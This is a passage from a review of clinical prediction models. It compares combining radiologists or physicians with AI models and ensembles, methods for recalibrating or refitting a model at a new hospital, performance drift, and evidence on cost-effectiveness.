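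Domingues (2026), in *From engineering principles to healthcare practice*, proposes a three-part framework for combining rules with models. A formal vocabulary defines medical concepts and their relationships. If-then rules, which Domingues calls "clinical guardrails", enforce guidelines and safety limits. A third component chooses a data-driven or probabilistic method to suit each decision. The prototype also fills in templates to explain its recommendations to clinicians.

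Domingues tested the prototype on a US cancer registry and on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV. Its rate of contraindicated recommendations was 6%, compared with 18% for purely data-driven models. (Domingues calls this a 78% reduction in guideline violations, but a fall from 18% to 6% is a 67% reduction.) The AUROC was 0.84 on the cancer task and 0.87 on the intensive-care task, and clinicians rated the clarity of the decisions 6.2 out of 7.

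Software that enforces guidelines should break fewer of them, so the result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. The remaining 6% is more informative. The rules failed to block a third of the contraindicated recommendations, perhaps because no rule covered them or because the record lacked a necessary fact. Both datasets consist of past records, so the test can't show whether patients would have done better.

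Rules have one clear advantage at a new hospital. A drug that is dangerous in kidney failure is dangerous everywhere, and a rule about it, unlike a model, can't learn a shortcut from one hospital's scanners. But the rule and the model rely on the same record, so both can fail if nobody has entered the patient's kidney function. A rule that blocks a treatment doesn't change the model's predicted risks, so the hospital still has to recalibrate them.

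Guidelines can contradict each other. In *A hybrid decision support system using rule-based and AI methods*, Domingues describes OnCATs, a system with 1,236 rules from 23 guidelines on prostate cancer. When rules conflict, OnCATs chooses between them by their order of precedence, the date of the guideline and how specific each rule is. Although the paper's title mentions AI methods, OnCATs has no learned component yet.

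In a test on ten published case reports, OnCATs put every patient in the right risk group. Its treatment recommendations did less well, but it is unclear by how much. Their agreement with the treatment patients actually received is 0.80 in the abstract and four out of ten in the results section, even though the software suggested an average of 4.4 options per patient. Domingues blames the mismatches mainly on a crude estimate of life expectancy and on incomplete case reports.

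A learned survival model could replace that estimate, and Domingues plans to add one. The rules would then use the model's prediction as an input rather than check it. If the model wrongly predicted that a man had three years to live, the rules would correctly apply the guideline for that life expectancy but recommend the wrong treatment for him.

### Merging a radiologist's score with a model's

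In 2024, Cai and colleagues tested a combination of radiologist and model on prostate MRI scans. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Model Effective in Detecting Prostate Cancer* (2024) describes a dataset of 5,735 examinations of 5,215 patients, 1,514 of which showed clinically significant cancer. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability of such cancer from the whole scan, without telling it where the tumours were. Radiologists instead look for individual lesions and grade them on the five-point PI-RADS scale. This difference gives some reason to expect the model and radiologists to make different errors.

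Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, give the AUROCs.

| Test set | Network | Radiologists | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, all 400 scans | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Internal, 228 scans with a tissue diagnosis | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| External, 204 scans | 0.86 (0.80–0.91) | 0.84 (0.79–0.90) | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) |

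In the external test, the combination outperformed the radiologists by 0.05 and the network, the better of the two, by 0.03. The gain over the network is more than twice the 0.012 that stacking added to boosted trees in the study of deteriorating ward patients, but it is imprecise because the test had only 204 scans.

The middle row suggests that the internal results overstate the radiologists' accuracy. Men whose scans look clear often don't have a biopsy, so the full set includes many patients whose status depends partly on the radiologist's reading. Among men with a tissue diagnosis, the radiologists' AUROC was 0.11 lower, and the combination was only 0.02 better than the network alone.

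Other hospitals have had similar results. *Predicting clinically significant prostate cancer with a deep learning approach* combined PI-RADS scores with a network trained at three hospitals, and tested the combination on 645 men at four others. The combination ranked patients better than PI-RADS scores alone in every external group except one. Prostate MRI is a favourable case for combining because neither AI nor radiologists are much weaker than the other. Across ten studies, Chen and colleagues found that AI had an AUROC only 0.018 higher than radiologists, a difference that was not significant.

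### Showing the model's output to the clinician

In Cai and colleagues' study, the radiologists gave their scores without seeing the network's output, and the researchers merged the two sets of scores afterwards. The researchers said their next step was to study how radiologists use the output. Most hospitals would want to give a model's output as advice to a clinician who then decides, and the result can be quite different from that of merging scores.

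Suppose a radiologist and a model each classify 80 of 100 scans correctly. Both are right on 70 scans and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right on 10 of those. A radiologist who always follows the model gets 80 right, and so does one who always ignores it. The model's advice helps only if the radiologist can tell which disagreements the model has right. A radiologist who chose correctly in 15 of the 20 disagreements would get 85 scans right. The maximum is 90, because both are wrong on the remaining 10.

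A formula that combines a radiologist's score with a model's uses only those two numbers. If the radiologist puts the risk at 40% and the model puts it at 90%, the average is 65%, so the more extreme score determines which side of 50% the result falls on. Averaging works well when whichever of the two is right also tends to be more certain. A radiologist who sees the model's output can use other information, and may notice, for example, that the model has highlighted a blurred part of the image. But a radiologist who sees the output before forming a view may also adopt the model's errors, and the two judgements are then no longer independent.

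In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how AI advice affected 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. Each reader assessed the same 60 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The scans came from a pool of 360 men, 122 of whom had significant cancer. The AI was an ensemble that averaged the outputs of five networks, and it gave readers a map of suspicious areas and a score from 1 to 10.

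The AI's advice raised the readers' average AUROC from 0.882 to 0.916, their sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.947, so the readers gained about half of what they would have by copying its ranking of the patients. Less experienced readers improved more than experts (by 0.053 compared with 0.018).

The AI may have performed better than it would elsewhere, because 286 of the 360 scans came from hospitals that also supplied its development data. Experienced readers who don't know how well a model works at their own hospital have good reason not to copy its answers.

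Readers gave a different PI-RADS score with AI than without it in a third of the assessments. In 8% they changed a negative result to a positive one, and in 9% they did the reverse. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, since a radiologist who reads the same scan twice won't always give it the same score.

AI advice made almost no difference in a smaller test of a commercial system. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six readers assessed 100 patients, and the AUROC was 0.87 with AI and 0.86 without. Sensitivity was slightly lower with AI (87% compared with 89%). The two residents changed 19 scores and the two experts changed seven. In *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, nine clinicians improved their accuracy from 80% to 86% with another system. The studies used different software and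 different readers, so the results don't show which matters more.

AI advice can also save time. In a trial that Chen and colleagues describe, it cut the median time to read a prostate scan from 423 to 185 seconds. A hospital might find this worthwhile even without a gain in accuracy, provided the readers still check the scans themselves.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Reader studies use old scans, so a reader's mistakes don't affect the patient. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 105,934 women in Sweden. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, so the control group already combined two judgements. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

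| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met this aim but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

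The rise in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the roughly 80 extra cancers found at screening rather than the roughly 11 fewer interval cancers. Earlier detection may have helped many of the women with these extra cancers, but others may have had a slow-growing cancer that the next screening would have caught, or one that would never have caused symptoms.

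The trial is still the best evidence here that a clinician and a model can work well together, because it followed real patients and had a randomly assigned control group. It tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the help with detection. The sorting also reduces the number of second readings, which affects the cost of screening. The AI did not make the diagnosis, but it had some control over the process because it determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

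### Groups of language models

Researchers can give several language models the same written case and merge their lists of possible diagnoses. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top five. Single models got 59.0% of cases right on average, pairs 69.1%, groups of three 75.3%, and all four together 78.0%.

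Combining the four models improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points over the best one, GPT-4, and by 19 points over the average model. The comparison with GPT-4 is more relevant because a hospital would otherwise use the best model. The other three models averaged 54.6% individually, which implies that GPT-4 alone scored about 72%. The 6-point gain is still useful, and the three weaker models together reached 70.0%, almost as much as GPT-4.

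*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) examined combining physicians' diagnoses with those of language models. The study used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases that other doctors submit, and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models diagnosed the same cases: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B.

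Physicians and models may use different words for the same disease, so the researchers first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary. They then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied the points by the weight of the physician or model that made the list, and added them up across lists. For example, suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and a model lists heart failure and then a blood clot in the lung. If both have a weight of 1, heart failure ranks first with 1.5 points and pneumonia second with 1.

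The weights come from a separate fifth of the cases. Each member starts with a weight of 1. When a member gets a case right, its weight rises by the share of the group that got the case wrong. In a group of five, a member gains 0.8 if it is the only one to get a case right and nothing if all five do. All physicians share one weight because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

The five models combined included the right diagnosis in their top five more often than any single model did, but their first diagnosis was right only about as often as the best single model's. Combining models is therefore more useful for suggesting possible diagnoses to a doctor than for giving a single answer.

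Adding one physician improved every language model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician did. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

### Shared errors among models and physicians

Physicians could improve on the models because the two made partly different errors. The most accurate model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and a single physician included it in about 30% of those. But the errors were far from independent, which can be checked by comparing the published percentages with what chance would produce.

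| | Best model and one physician | Best model and five physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses the diagnosis | 34% | 34% |
| Physicians miss it | 49% | 22% |
| Both would miss it if errors were unrelated | 17% | 7% |
| Both actually miss it | 24% | 15% |

Combining opinions helps less with cases that everyone finds hard. Two language models gave the same first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. Agreement among three language models should therefore reassure a doctor less than agreement from a colleague.

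Components that work in different ways may share fewer errors. In *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, Abdullahi, Mercurio and colleagues (2024) combined ClinicalBERT, a small language model, with a search engine for 33 million medical abstracts. They trained ClinicalBERT on hospital notes with known diagnoses. The search engine needs no training cases, so it did better than ClinicalBERT on diagnoses with fewer than five examples in the training data. Merging the two ranked lists gave better results than either component alone in most conditions.

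### From written cases to patients

Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value, which may exclude the simplest and hardest cases. The physicians also performed rather poorly compared with ordinary practice, and 59% were still in training. Whoever writes a case also does part of the diagnostic work by deciding which symptoms and test results to include.

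As in Cai and colleagues' study, a formula combined the answers, and no physician saw a model's list. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), clinicians did see a model's suggestions. Specialists who did not know what help each clinician had received rated the lists of diagnoses. They gave the highest ratings to the lists from clinicians who had the model's help and to those from the model alone.

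All five models in Zöller and colleagues' study date from 2023 or early 2024, and none of the other diagnostic studies described here used a later one. Newer models have since replaced them, so the size of the gains is out of date. If a model misses the diagnosis in 10% of cases instead of 34%, and a physician still catches 30% of its misses, the physician can add at most 3 percentage points instead of 10. The physician could also catch a smaller share of the misses if the remaining cases are hard for everyone.

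Asking several physicians about every patient would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting a second physician only when the first is unsure or disagrees with a group of language models. This resembles the Swedish trial, where AI determined which mammograms needed a second reader. It would limit the extra work to those cases, but it would not catch errors that the physician and the models share.

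## Adapting one model to each hospital

Instead of combining several models, a hospital can adjust a single model to its own patients. The adjustments below are listed in order of how much local data they need, starting with the least.

| Adjustment | What the hospital estimates | Local data needed | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | One cut-off | Scores, plus outcomes if the aim is a certain sensitivity | Too many or too few alerts |
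| New intercept | One number | The model's predictions and how common the outcome is | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
| New intercept and slope | Two numbers | Predictions and outcomes of individual patients | Also risks that are too extreme or too bunched |
| Refitting | A weight for every predictor | Predictors and outcomes of many patients | Also a wrong ranking |
| Local model | Everything, including which predictors to use | The most | Also a poor choice of predictors |

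*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* advises researchers to try updating an existing model before developing a new one, because updating keeps the information from the original data and requires estimating fewer parameters. According to the review, if a model ranks new patients well by risk but its predicted risks are inaccurate, a simple recalibration often works about as well as a more extensive revision.

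### Choosing a new threshold

A hospital that can handle 20 alerts a day can run a model silently for a few weeks and set the alert threshold at the score that would have triggered 20 a day, which requires no outcome data. If the hospital instead wants to catch a certain share of cases, it has to know which patients had the outcome, and the estimate is imprecise when there are few cases. With 50 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. With 200 cases, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%.

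Changing the threshold can make a tool usable again if it still ranks patients well. At Stanford, for example, a lower threshold would have let the chest X-ray network catch many of the cases of fluid in the lungs that it missed, though it would also have caused some false alarms. A new threshold doesn't correct the predicted risks, however, which matters whenever a doctor or patient reads the percentage itself.

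### Changing the intercept

Recalibration usually works on the log-odds of the predicted risk, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]:

logit(p_new) = a + b·logit(p_old)

Here p_old is the original model's prediction, a is the intercept and b is the slope. If a = 0 and b = 1, the prediction stays the same. The simplest recalibration keeps b at 1 and estimates only a.

Suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of the patients a model was built from and in 4% at a new hospital, and nothing else differs. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes models that predict antibiotic resistance before the laboratory has grown the bacteria, gives the correction for this case. Its web application lets an outside hospital enter its own resistance rate, then subtracts the log-odds of the old rate and adds those of the new one:

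a = logit(0.04) − logit(0.10) = −3.18 + 2.20 = −0.98

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. The corrected log-odds are −1.83, a risk of about 14%. The calculation is easier in odds. The odds of the outcome are 0.111 at the old rate and 0.042 at the new one, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.375. This patient's odds fall from 0.43 to 0.16.

"Nothing else differs" means that patients with the outcome look the same in both places, and so do patients without it. If the outcome is rarer because the new hospital's patients are younger, a model that includes age already predicts lower risks for them, and the correction would count the difference twice, lowering a correct prediction of 30% to 14%. A safer method is to compare the observed rate with the model's average prediction at the new hospital and choose the a that makes them equal. If both are already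 4%, a is zero.

The estimate's precision also depends on how many outcomes the hospital has counted. If 40 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 5.4%. The corrected risk for the patient above would then lie between about 11% and 18%.

Even a rough correction can improve a model substantially. APACHE III-j, an American model that predicts death in intensive care, overestimated the risk for Japanese patients more than twofold until researchers recalibrated it on Japanese data (cited in Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*).

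### Why recalibration cannot repair the ranking

Changing the intercept shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC don't change. In the example, a patient at 30% drops to 14% and a patient at 20% drops to 9%. If the second patient was actually sicker, the model still ranks the two in the wrong order.

The slope b spreads the predictions out, or pulls them closer together if overfitting has made them too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. As long as b is positive, the predictions again stay in the same order.

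A formula that adjusts only a model's output cannot separate patients to whom the model gave the same risk. If a model gives a 20% risk to two patients whose true risks are 10% and 30%, any recalibration will still give both the same number. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish this kind of error from errors in the intercept, the slope or the shape of the curve, and concludes that this kind calls for retraining or for new information about the patients. The readmission models at the four Boston hospitals had this problem.

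An intermediate option is to estimate a and b separately for each group of diagnoses, as *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does. This keeps the ranking of patients within each group but can change how patients from different groups rank against each other, so the overall AUROC can change.

### When refitting pays off

Refitting keeps the model's predictors but re-estimates their weights. The four health systems that tuned Epic's second sepsis model to their own past patients did something similar. Whether refitting works better than recalibration depends mostly on how many patients in the local data had the outcome.

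Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score from 14 questions in a 2015 survey of American school students, such as whether a student had been bullied or slept too little, and applied it to four later surveys. About 10% of students reported a suicide attempt in the past year. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. The researchers then updated the score with each method, using data from between 250 and 4,000 students in the new survey, and repeated the test 50 times.

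With 250 students, of whom about 25 had attempted suicide, refitting lowered the median AUROC by around 0.04. Changing only the intercept did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. With 1,000 students, the new intercept brought calibration within a strict tolerance in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000 it did so in 92% to 100%. The tolerance allowed a true 10% risk to appear as anything from about 9% to 11%, if the slope was right. These are anonymous surveys a few years apart, and two hospitals may differ more than two surveys do. The sample needed depends on the number of outcomes, about 100 per 1,000 students here, so a hospital where the outcome is rarer needs correspondingly more patients.

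Elayan and colleagues tested what happens when the relation between predictors and outcome changes. They simulated 2,592 situations in which a team has data on some patients from its own population and others from a related one. Using the outside patients' data generally helped, and a model built on those data and then recalibrated often performed better than one built on local patients alone. However, changing only the intercept worked poorly when the predictors' effects differed between the populations, and changing both the intercept and the slope gave less stable calibration.

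The most consistent method trained one model on all the patients and gave more weight to outside patients who resembled the local ones. Reweighting had barely helped in Boston, but there the training didn't use the local patients' outcomes. The group that reported this result also developed the method, so the result needs independent testing.

A hospital can use a statistical test to choose the update. The closed testing procedure compares the original model with versions that have a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a full refit. It selects the refit only if there is enough evidence that the predictors' weights have changed. Data with few outcomes will rarely provide that evidence, so the procedure is appropriately cautious with them. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied it to Dutch heart-valve data. However,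 *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that neither this procedure nor constant refitting ever outperformed plain recalibration, and both often needed much more data to match it.

### Local models in intensive care

A hospital can also train its own model from scratch. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) studied how many patients this takes in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*. The study is eight years old and used only logistic regression for its main results, but few others have measured this so directly. The researchers used data from 50,106 intensive-care stays at 46 American hospitals. They trained one model to predict death in hospital, using data from half of the hospitals, and tested it on the rest.

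At the largest test hospital, the researchers set aside 500 patients and made the others available 200 at a time. At each step they recalibrated the transferred model and built a new one from the local patients alone. The local model's AUROC started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients, still well below the transferred model's 0.849. Other hospitals they examined showed the same pattern. The models had 82 predictors, so a few hundred patients were too few, and a local model with ten well-chosen predictors would probably have started higher.

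The transferred model's AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 across the test hospitals. For every 100 deaths it predicted, 56 occurred at one hospital and 143 at another. Some of this difference between predicted and actual deaths is chance, since the smallest hospitals had only a little over 500 stays, but a new intercept for each hospital would have corrected much of the rest. It would not have raised the AUROC of 0.688, because changing the intercept doesn't change how the model ranks patients within a hospital.

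### Centre-specific models for IVF

Fertility clinics are a good place to compare local and national models because the UK and the United States have large registers and many clinics have long records of their own. In *Pretreatment prediction for IVF outcomes*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested four published models, built on data from British or American patients, on 26,382 treatment cycles at one clinic in Xiamen, China. Their AUROCs were between 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.71 for a model built at the clinic.

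The local model's lead of 0.02 to 0.04 is small, and it may be overstated because, according to Shahzad and colleagues, the figure of 0.71 comes from the whole cohort, most of which the team had used to build the model. The four outside models all underestimated the chance of a baby, which was their clearer fault. The best calibrated was one the researchers had rescaled, with a slope of 1.12 and an intercept of 0.06, close to the ideal of 1 and 0. For most couples in Xiamen, a rescaled foreign model would therefore have served nearly as well as the local one.

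Yao and colleagues, as summarised by Shahzad and colleagues, made a similar comparison with 4,635 patients at six American centres. They compared machine-learning models built for each centre with the model based on the national register, testing both on patients from a later period. The AUROC did not differ, but the centre-specific models had a better Brier score and a larger area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity (0.75 compared with 0.69, where random guessing would score about 0.57).

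Shahzad and colleagues interpret this as support for local calibration more than for better ranking. The Brier score is consistent with that, but the area under the PPV curve depends only on the order of the patients. A new intercept at each centre could not have raised the area within that centre, so the local models must have reordered some patients. The summary does not compare the local models with a recalibrated national model, which would take a clinic fewer resources.

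A hospital can sometimes use an existing model with little or no adjustment. Leijdekkers and colleagues found that two UK models accurately predicted the chance of a baby over several rounds of fertility treatment in another setting and a more recent period, and that only one needed minor recalibration. A clinic with tens of thousands of past cycles can reasonably build its own model, but one with a few hundred would do better to adjust an existing one.

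### Training on many hospitals at once

Developers can make a model easier to transfer before any hospital adapts it. When they pool patients from several hospitals, they often ignore which hospital each patient came from. A mixed-effects model takes it into account. For a continuous outcome such as length of stay, the simplest version is

outcome = fixed effects of the predictors + hospital effect + residual

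In a mixed-effects model, the fixed effects are the same for every hospital. The hospital effect raises or lowers all of one hospital's outcomes, and the model assumes that these effects vary around zero. If one hospital has old patients and keeps everyone in bed for a long time, an ordinary regression may make age appear to lengthen stays. A mixed-effects model attributes more of the difference to the hospital and relies more on comparisons between patients at the same hospital.

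Nobody knows the hospital effect at a new site, so the model has to set it to zero there. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, asked whether anything is left to gain. They split the expected squared error at a new hospital into three parts:

error = error in the estimated fixed effects + variance between hospitals + residual variance

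Ordinary regression and the mixed-effects model have the same unavoidable error, which comes from differences between hospitals and residual error, so they can differ only in the avoidable part. In simulations with 200 patients from ten hospitals and ten predictors, the total error was 5.66 with ordinary regression and 5.47 with the mixed-effects model. Differences between hospitals accounted for four units and residual error for one, so the mixed-effects model removed almost 30% of the avoidable error but only 3.4% of the total. The reduction was 17% with 50 predictors and under 1% with 1,000 patients from 50 hospitals. Drawing the same number of patients from more hospitals also reduced the error.

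Zhang and colleagues designed their test on real data as a stress test. From 206 hospitals in the eICU database, they chose the 20 with the most unusual average length of stay as test sites and trained on the next ten, which had 813 stays in total. The mixed-effects model's error was 5% lower (0.532 compared with 0.560, in squared log-hours), but they do not present this as the gain a typical hospital should expect.

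Most clinical models predict a yes-or-no outcome, for which the evidence is older and more limited. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which mixed-effects logistic regression ranked patients at new hospitals no better than ordinary logistic regression, and another in which it was better calibrated. The method does not reduce the variance between hospitals, which made up 57% of the variation in length of stay in the 20 test hospitals. A hospital can learn whether it is above or below average only from its own outcomes, and the simplest way to use them is to fit a new intercept.

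### Data-driven and causal methods

Ploddi and colleagues reviewed methods that aim to make a model transportable during development, and excluded model updating. Their search, which ran to August 2023, found 1,761 articles, of which they included 18. They divided the methods into two groups.

Data-driven methods include training on varied hospitals, ensembles, and reweighting patients to resemble the target population. Another is adversarial validation, which comes from credit scoring and is still rare in medicine. Developers train a second model to recognise patients from the target population, then test the clinical model mainly on the development patients who most resemble them.

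Causal methods start from a diagram of what causes what. Developers mark the variables that differ between hospitals independently of the other variables, such as how readily doctors prescribe statins. They then look for a set of predictors whose relationship to the outcome should be the same at every hospital. A simple version uses only causes of the outcome, assuming, for example, that the effect of smoking on the heart is the same everywhere. This rules out most diagnostic models, because they predict from symptoms, which are effects of the disease. A more elaborate method, "graph surgery", mathematically removes the influence of local prescribing from the model and keeps the stable information that remains.

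Causal methods are attractive because some need no data from the new hospital, but they require a correct causal diagram, and nobody can fully check one. The tests were also far removed from clinical practice, with graph surgery beating ordinary regression in simulations and on data about bicycle hire. Ploddi and colleagues consider the most important gap to be the lack of a comparison of all these methods on simulated and real data with different kinds of shift. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer has no good basis for choosing between a causal diagram, a reweighted regression and an ensemble.

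### Drift and repeated updating

A model adapted to a hospital can still get worse over time. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tracked their performance, along with that of the established score EuroSCORE II, from 2017 to early 2019. All six got worse on a combined measure of ranking, calibration and net benefit. Part of the decline was sudden, for example between October and December 2017, when the mix of patients and the importance of individual predictors also changed sharply. A hospital that checks its model once a year could miss a sudden drop for months.

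Regular retraining does not always help. Elayan and colleagues describe a kidney-injury model that did worse when retrained each year on the previous year's patients than when managed by a system that monitored performance, chose among several kinds of update and kept using older data. Ma and colleagues cite a study of about 13 million later outpatient visits in which suicide-risk models stayed accurate and yearly redevelopment brought no consistent benefit. These findings support repeating the local tests described earlier and updating a model only when they show a problem.

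Each update also needs to be tested on new patients. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* points out that a recalibrated model will always look well calibrated on the data used to estimate a and b, because the fitting has removed exactly the errors that the test detects.

When a model's alerts lead to treatment, the resulting outcomes are misleading for recalibration. For example, a sepsis model might correctly estimate a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, but only 15 develop sepsis because staff treat them early. If the hospital recalibrates on these outcomes, the model will give similar patients a risk of 15% the next year. If that is below the alert threshold, staff get no warning, and 30 of the next 100 patients develop sepsis. The problem gets worse as the alerts prevent more cases. Using outcomes from before the launch or from a silent trial avoids it, but those data become outdated.

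If a tool counts as a medical device, changing its algorithm can also require a new regulatory review. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, which suits routine recalibration with a fixed formula better than a refit whose result is unpredictable.

### Recalibrating an ensemble

An ensemble's output is a probability, so a hospital can recalibrate it with the same formula. In the earlier example, three models all overstated a risk of 10%, and no weighted average of them could get below 14%. Adjusting the intercept can correct this. Subtracting 0.61 from the log-odds of the plain average lowers the estimate from 17% to 10%.

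Recalibration should come after averaging, because averaging individually well-calibrated models tends to pull the predicted risks towards the middle. A recalibration slope above 1 can then spread them out again.

A hospital with too few outcomes for stacking can use a plain average of the models instead. It then has to estimate only the intercept, or the intercept and slope if it has enough cases.

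## What is known about cost-effectiveness

Recalibrating a model, refitting it and running several models together all cost money, and the better predictions may not be worth the expense. Researchers use "cost-effective" for three different claims: that a model is cheap to run because it needs little computing, that a tool saves a hospital money, or that a tool improves patients' health enough to justify its cost, even if it raises spending. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a model that runs on a laptop can trigger thousands of unnecessary scans.

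### Cheap to run

Wanyonyi, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction*, trained models to recognise coronary heart disease from 253,680 people's answers to a US health survey. They call their models "a cost-effective option" for clinics with few resources because the models need only modest computing power. They did not estimate the cost of tests or treatment, or any effect on health.

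In one study, a stacking ensemble took 142 seconds to train and used 65 megabytes of storage, while boosted trees took under 2 seconds and used 0.2 megabytes. The extra computing time costs almost nothing. The ensemble's accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 86.6% for the boosted trees. Both had a sensitivity of 89.1%, so the ensemble found no extra cases. Its slightly higher specificity would prevent about three false alarms per 1,000 people surveyed.

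Following up the people a model flags costs far more than running the model. Wanyonyi and colleagues tested their models on data they had balanced by adding artificial patients, so that half had heart disease. In that data, 85% of the people the ensemble flagged had the disease. Only 9.4% of people in the original survey had it. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the ensemble would flag about 84 people with heart disease and 140 without it per 1,000, so only 37% of those flagged would have it. The people with heart disease had reported it themselves in the survey, so a clinic would gain little by finding them.

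### Saving money

*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to use a hospital's own records of care. Despite its title, it is a retrospective before-and-after comparison. A 450-bed hospital in Palma, Spain, replaced a rule-based sepsis alert with a machine-learning model in 2019. The researchers compared 6,168 patients with sepsis from before the change with 1,871 from after it, excluding the pandemic period.

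The average cost of an admission fell 7%, from €26,517 to €24,630. The share of patients who went to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%, and stays were slightly shorter. Installation cost €200,000, and maintenance, including monitoring and retraining, costs €100,000 a year. The projected net benefit over five years was €3.55 million.

Other changes at the hospital could explain part of the fall in costs, because the earlier period began in 2011 and there was no comparison hospital. Costs changed only modestly when the tool went live and fell more after the pandemic, over three years later. The adjusted estimates, a reduction of 26% to 31%, are about four times the raw difference. Patients in the two periods were similar, so most of that gap probably comes from the statistical model's assumptions about how costs would have changed without the tool.

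Giglio and colleagues calculated savings by multiplying days in hospital by an official daily tariff. The tariff includes staff and buildings that the hospital pays for even when a bed is empty, so the savings are not cash, and they call their figures an upper bound. Their clinical outcomes were admissions to intensive care and length of stay, so the study does not show whether patients became healthier.

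### Measuring health gained for the money

The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year with a quality of life of 0.7 counts as 0.7. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of each extra QALY:

ICER = (cost with the new tool − cost with the alternative) / (QALYs with the new tool − QALYs with the alternative)

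A health service compares the ICER with a threshold, the most it is willing to pay for a QALY, such as £20,000 in England or $100,000 in many American analyses. If a tool costs less than the alternative and produces more QALYs, it is "dominant" and no threshold is needed. Net monetary benefit expresses the same comparison in money. It equals the extra QALYs multiplied by the threshold, minus the extra cost, and the tool is worth buying if the result is positive.

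This example uses an invented sepsis tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, at hospitals with 10,000 admissions a year. The software costs $100,000 a year, each alert takes $50 of staff time, and each true alert gains the patient 0.01 QALY, or about four days in full health. The last column shows an ensemble that raises sensitivity to 62% and costs $20,000 more.

| | Hospital A, 6% have sepsis | Hospital B, 2% have sepsis | Hospital A with the ensemble |
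|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 360 | 120 | 372 |
| False alerts | 940 | 980 | 940 |
| Cost of alerts | $65,000 | $55,000 | $65,600 |
| Total cost | $165,000 | $155,000 | $185,600 |
| QALYs gained | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.72 |
| Cost per QALY, compared with no tool | $46,000 | $129,000 | $50,000 |

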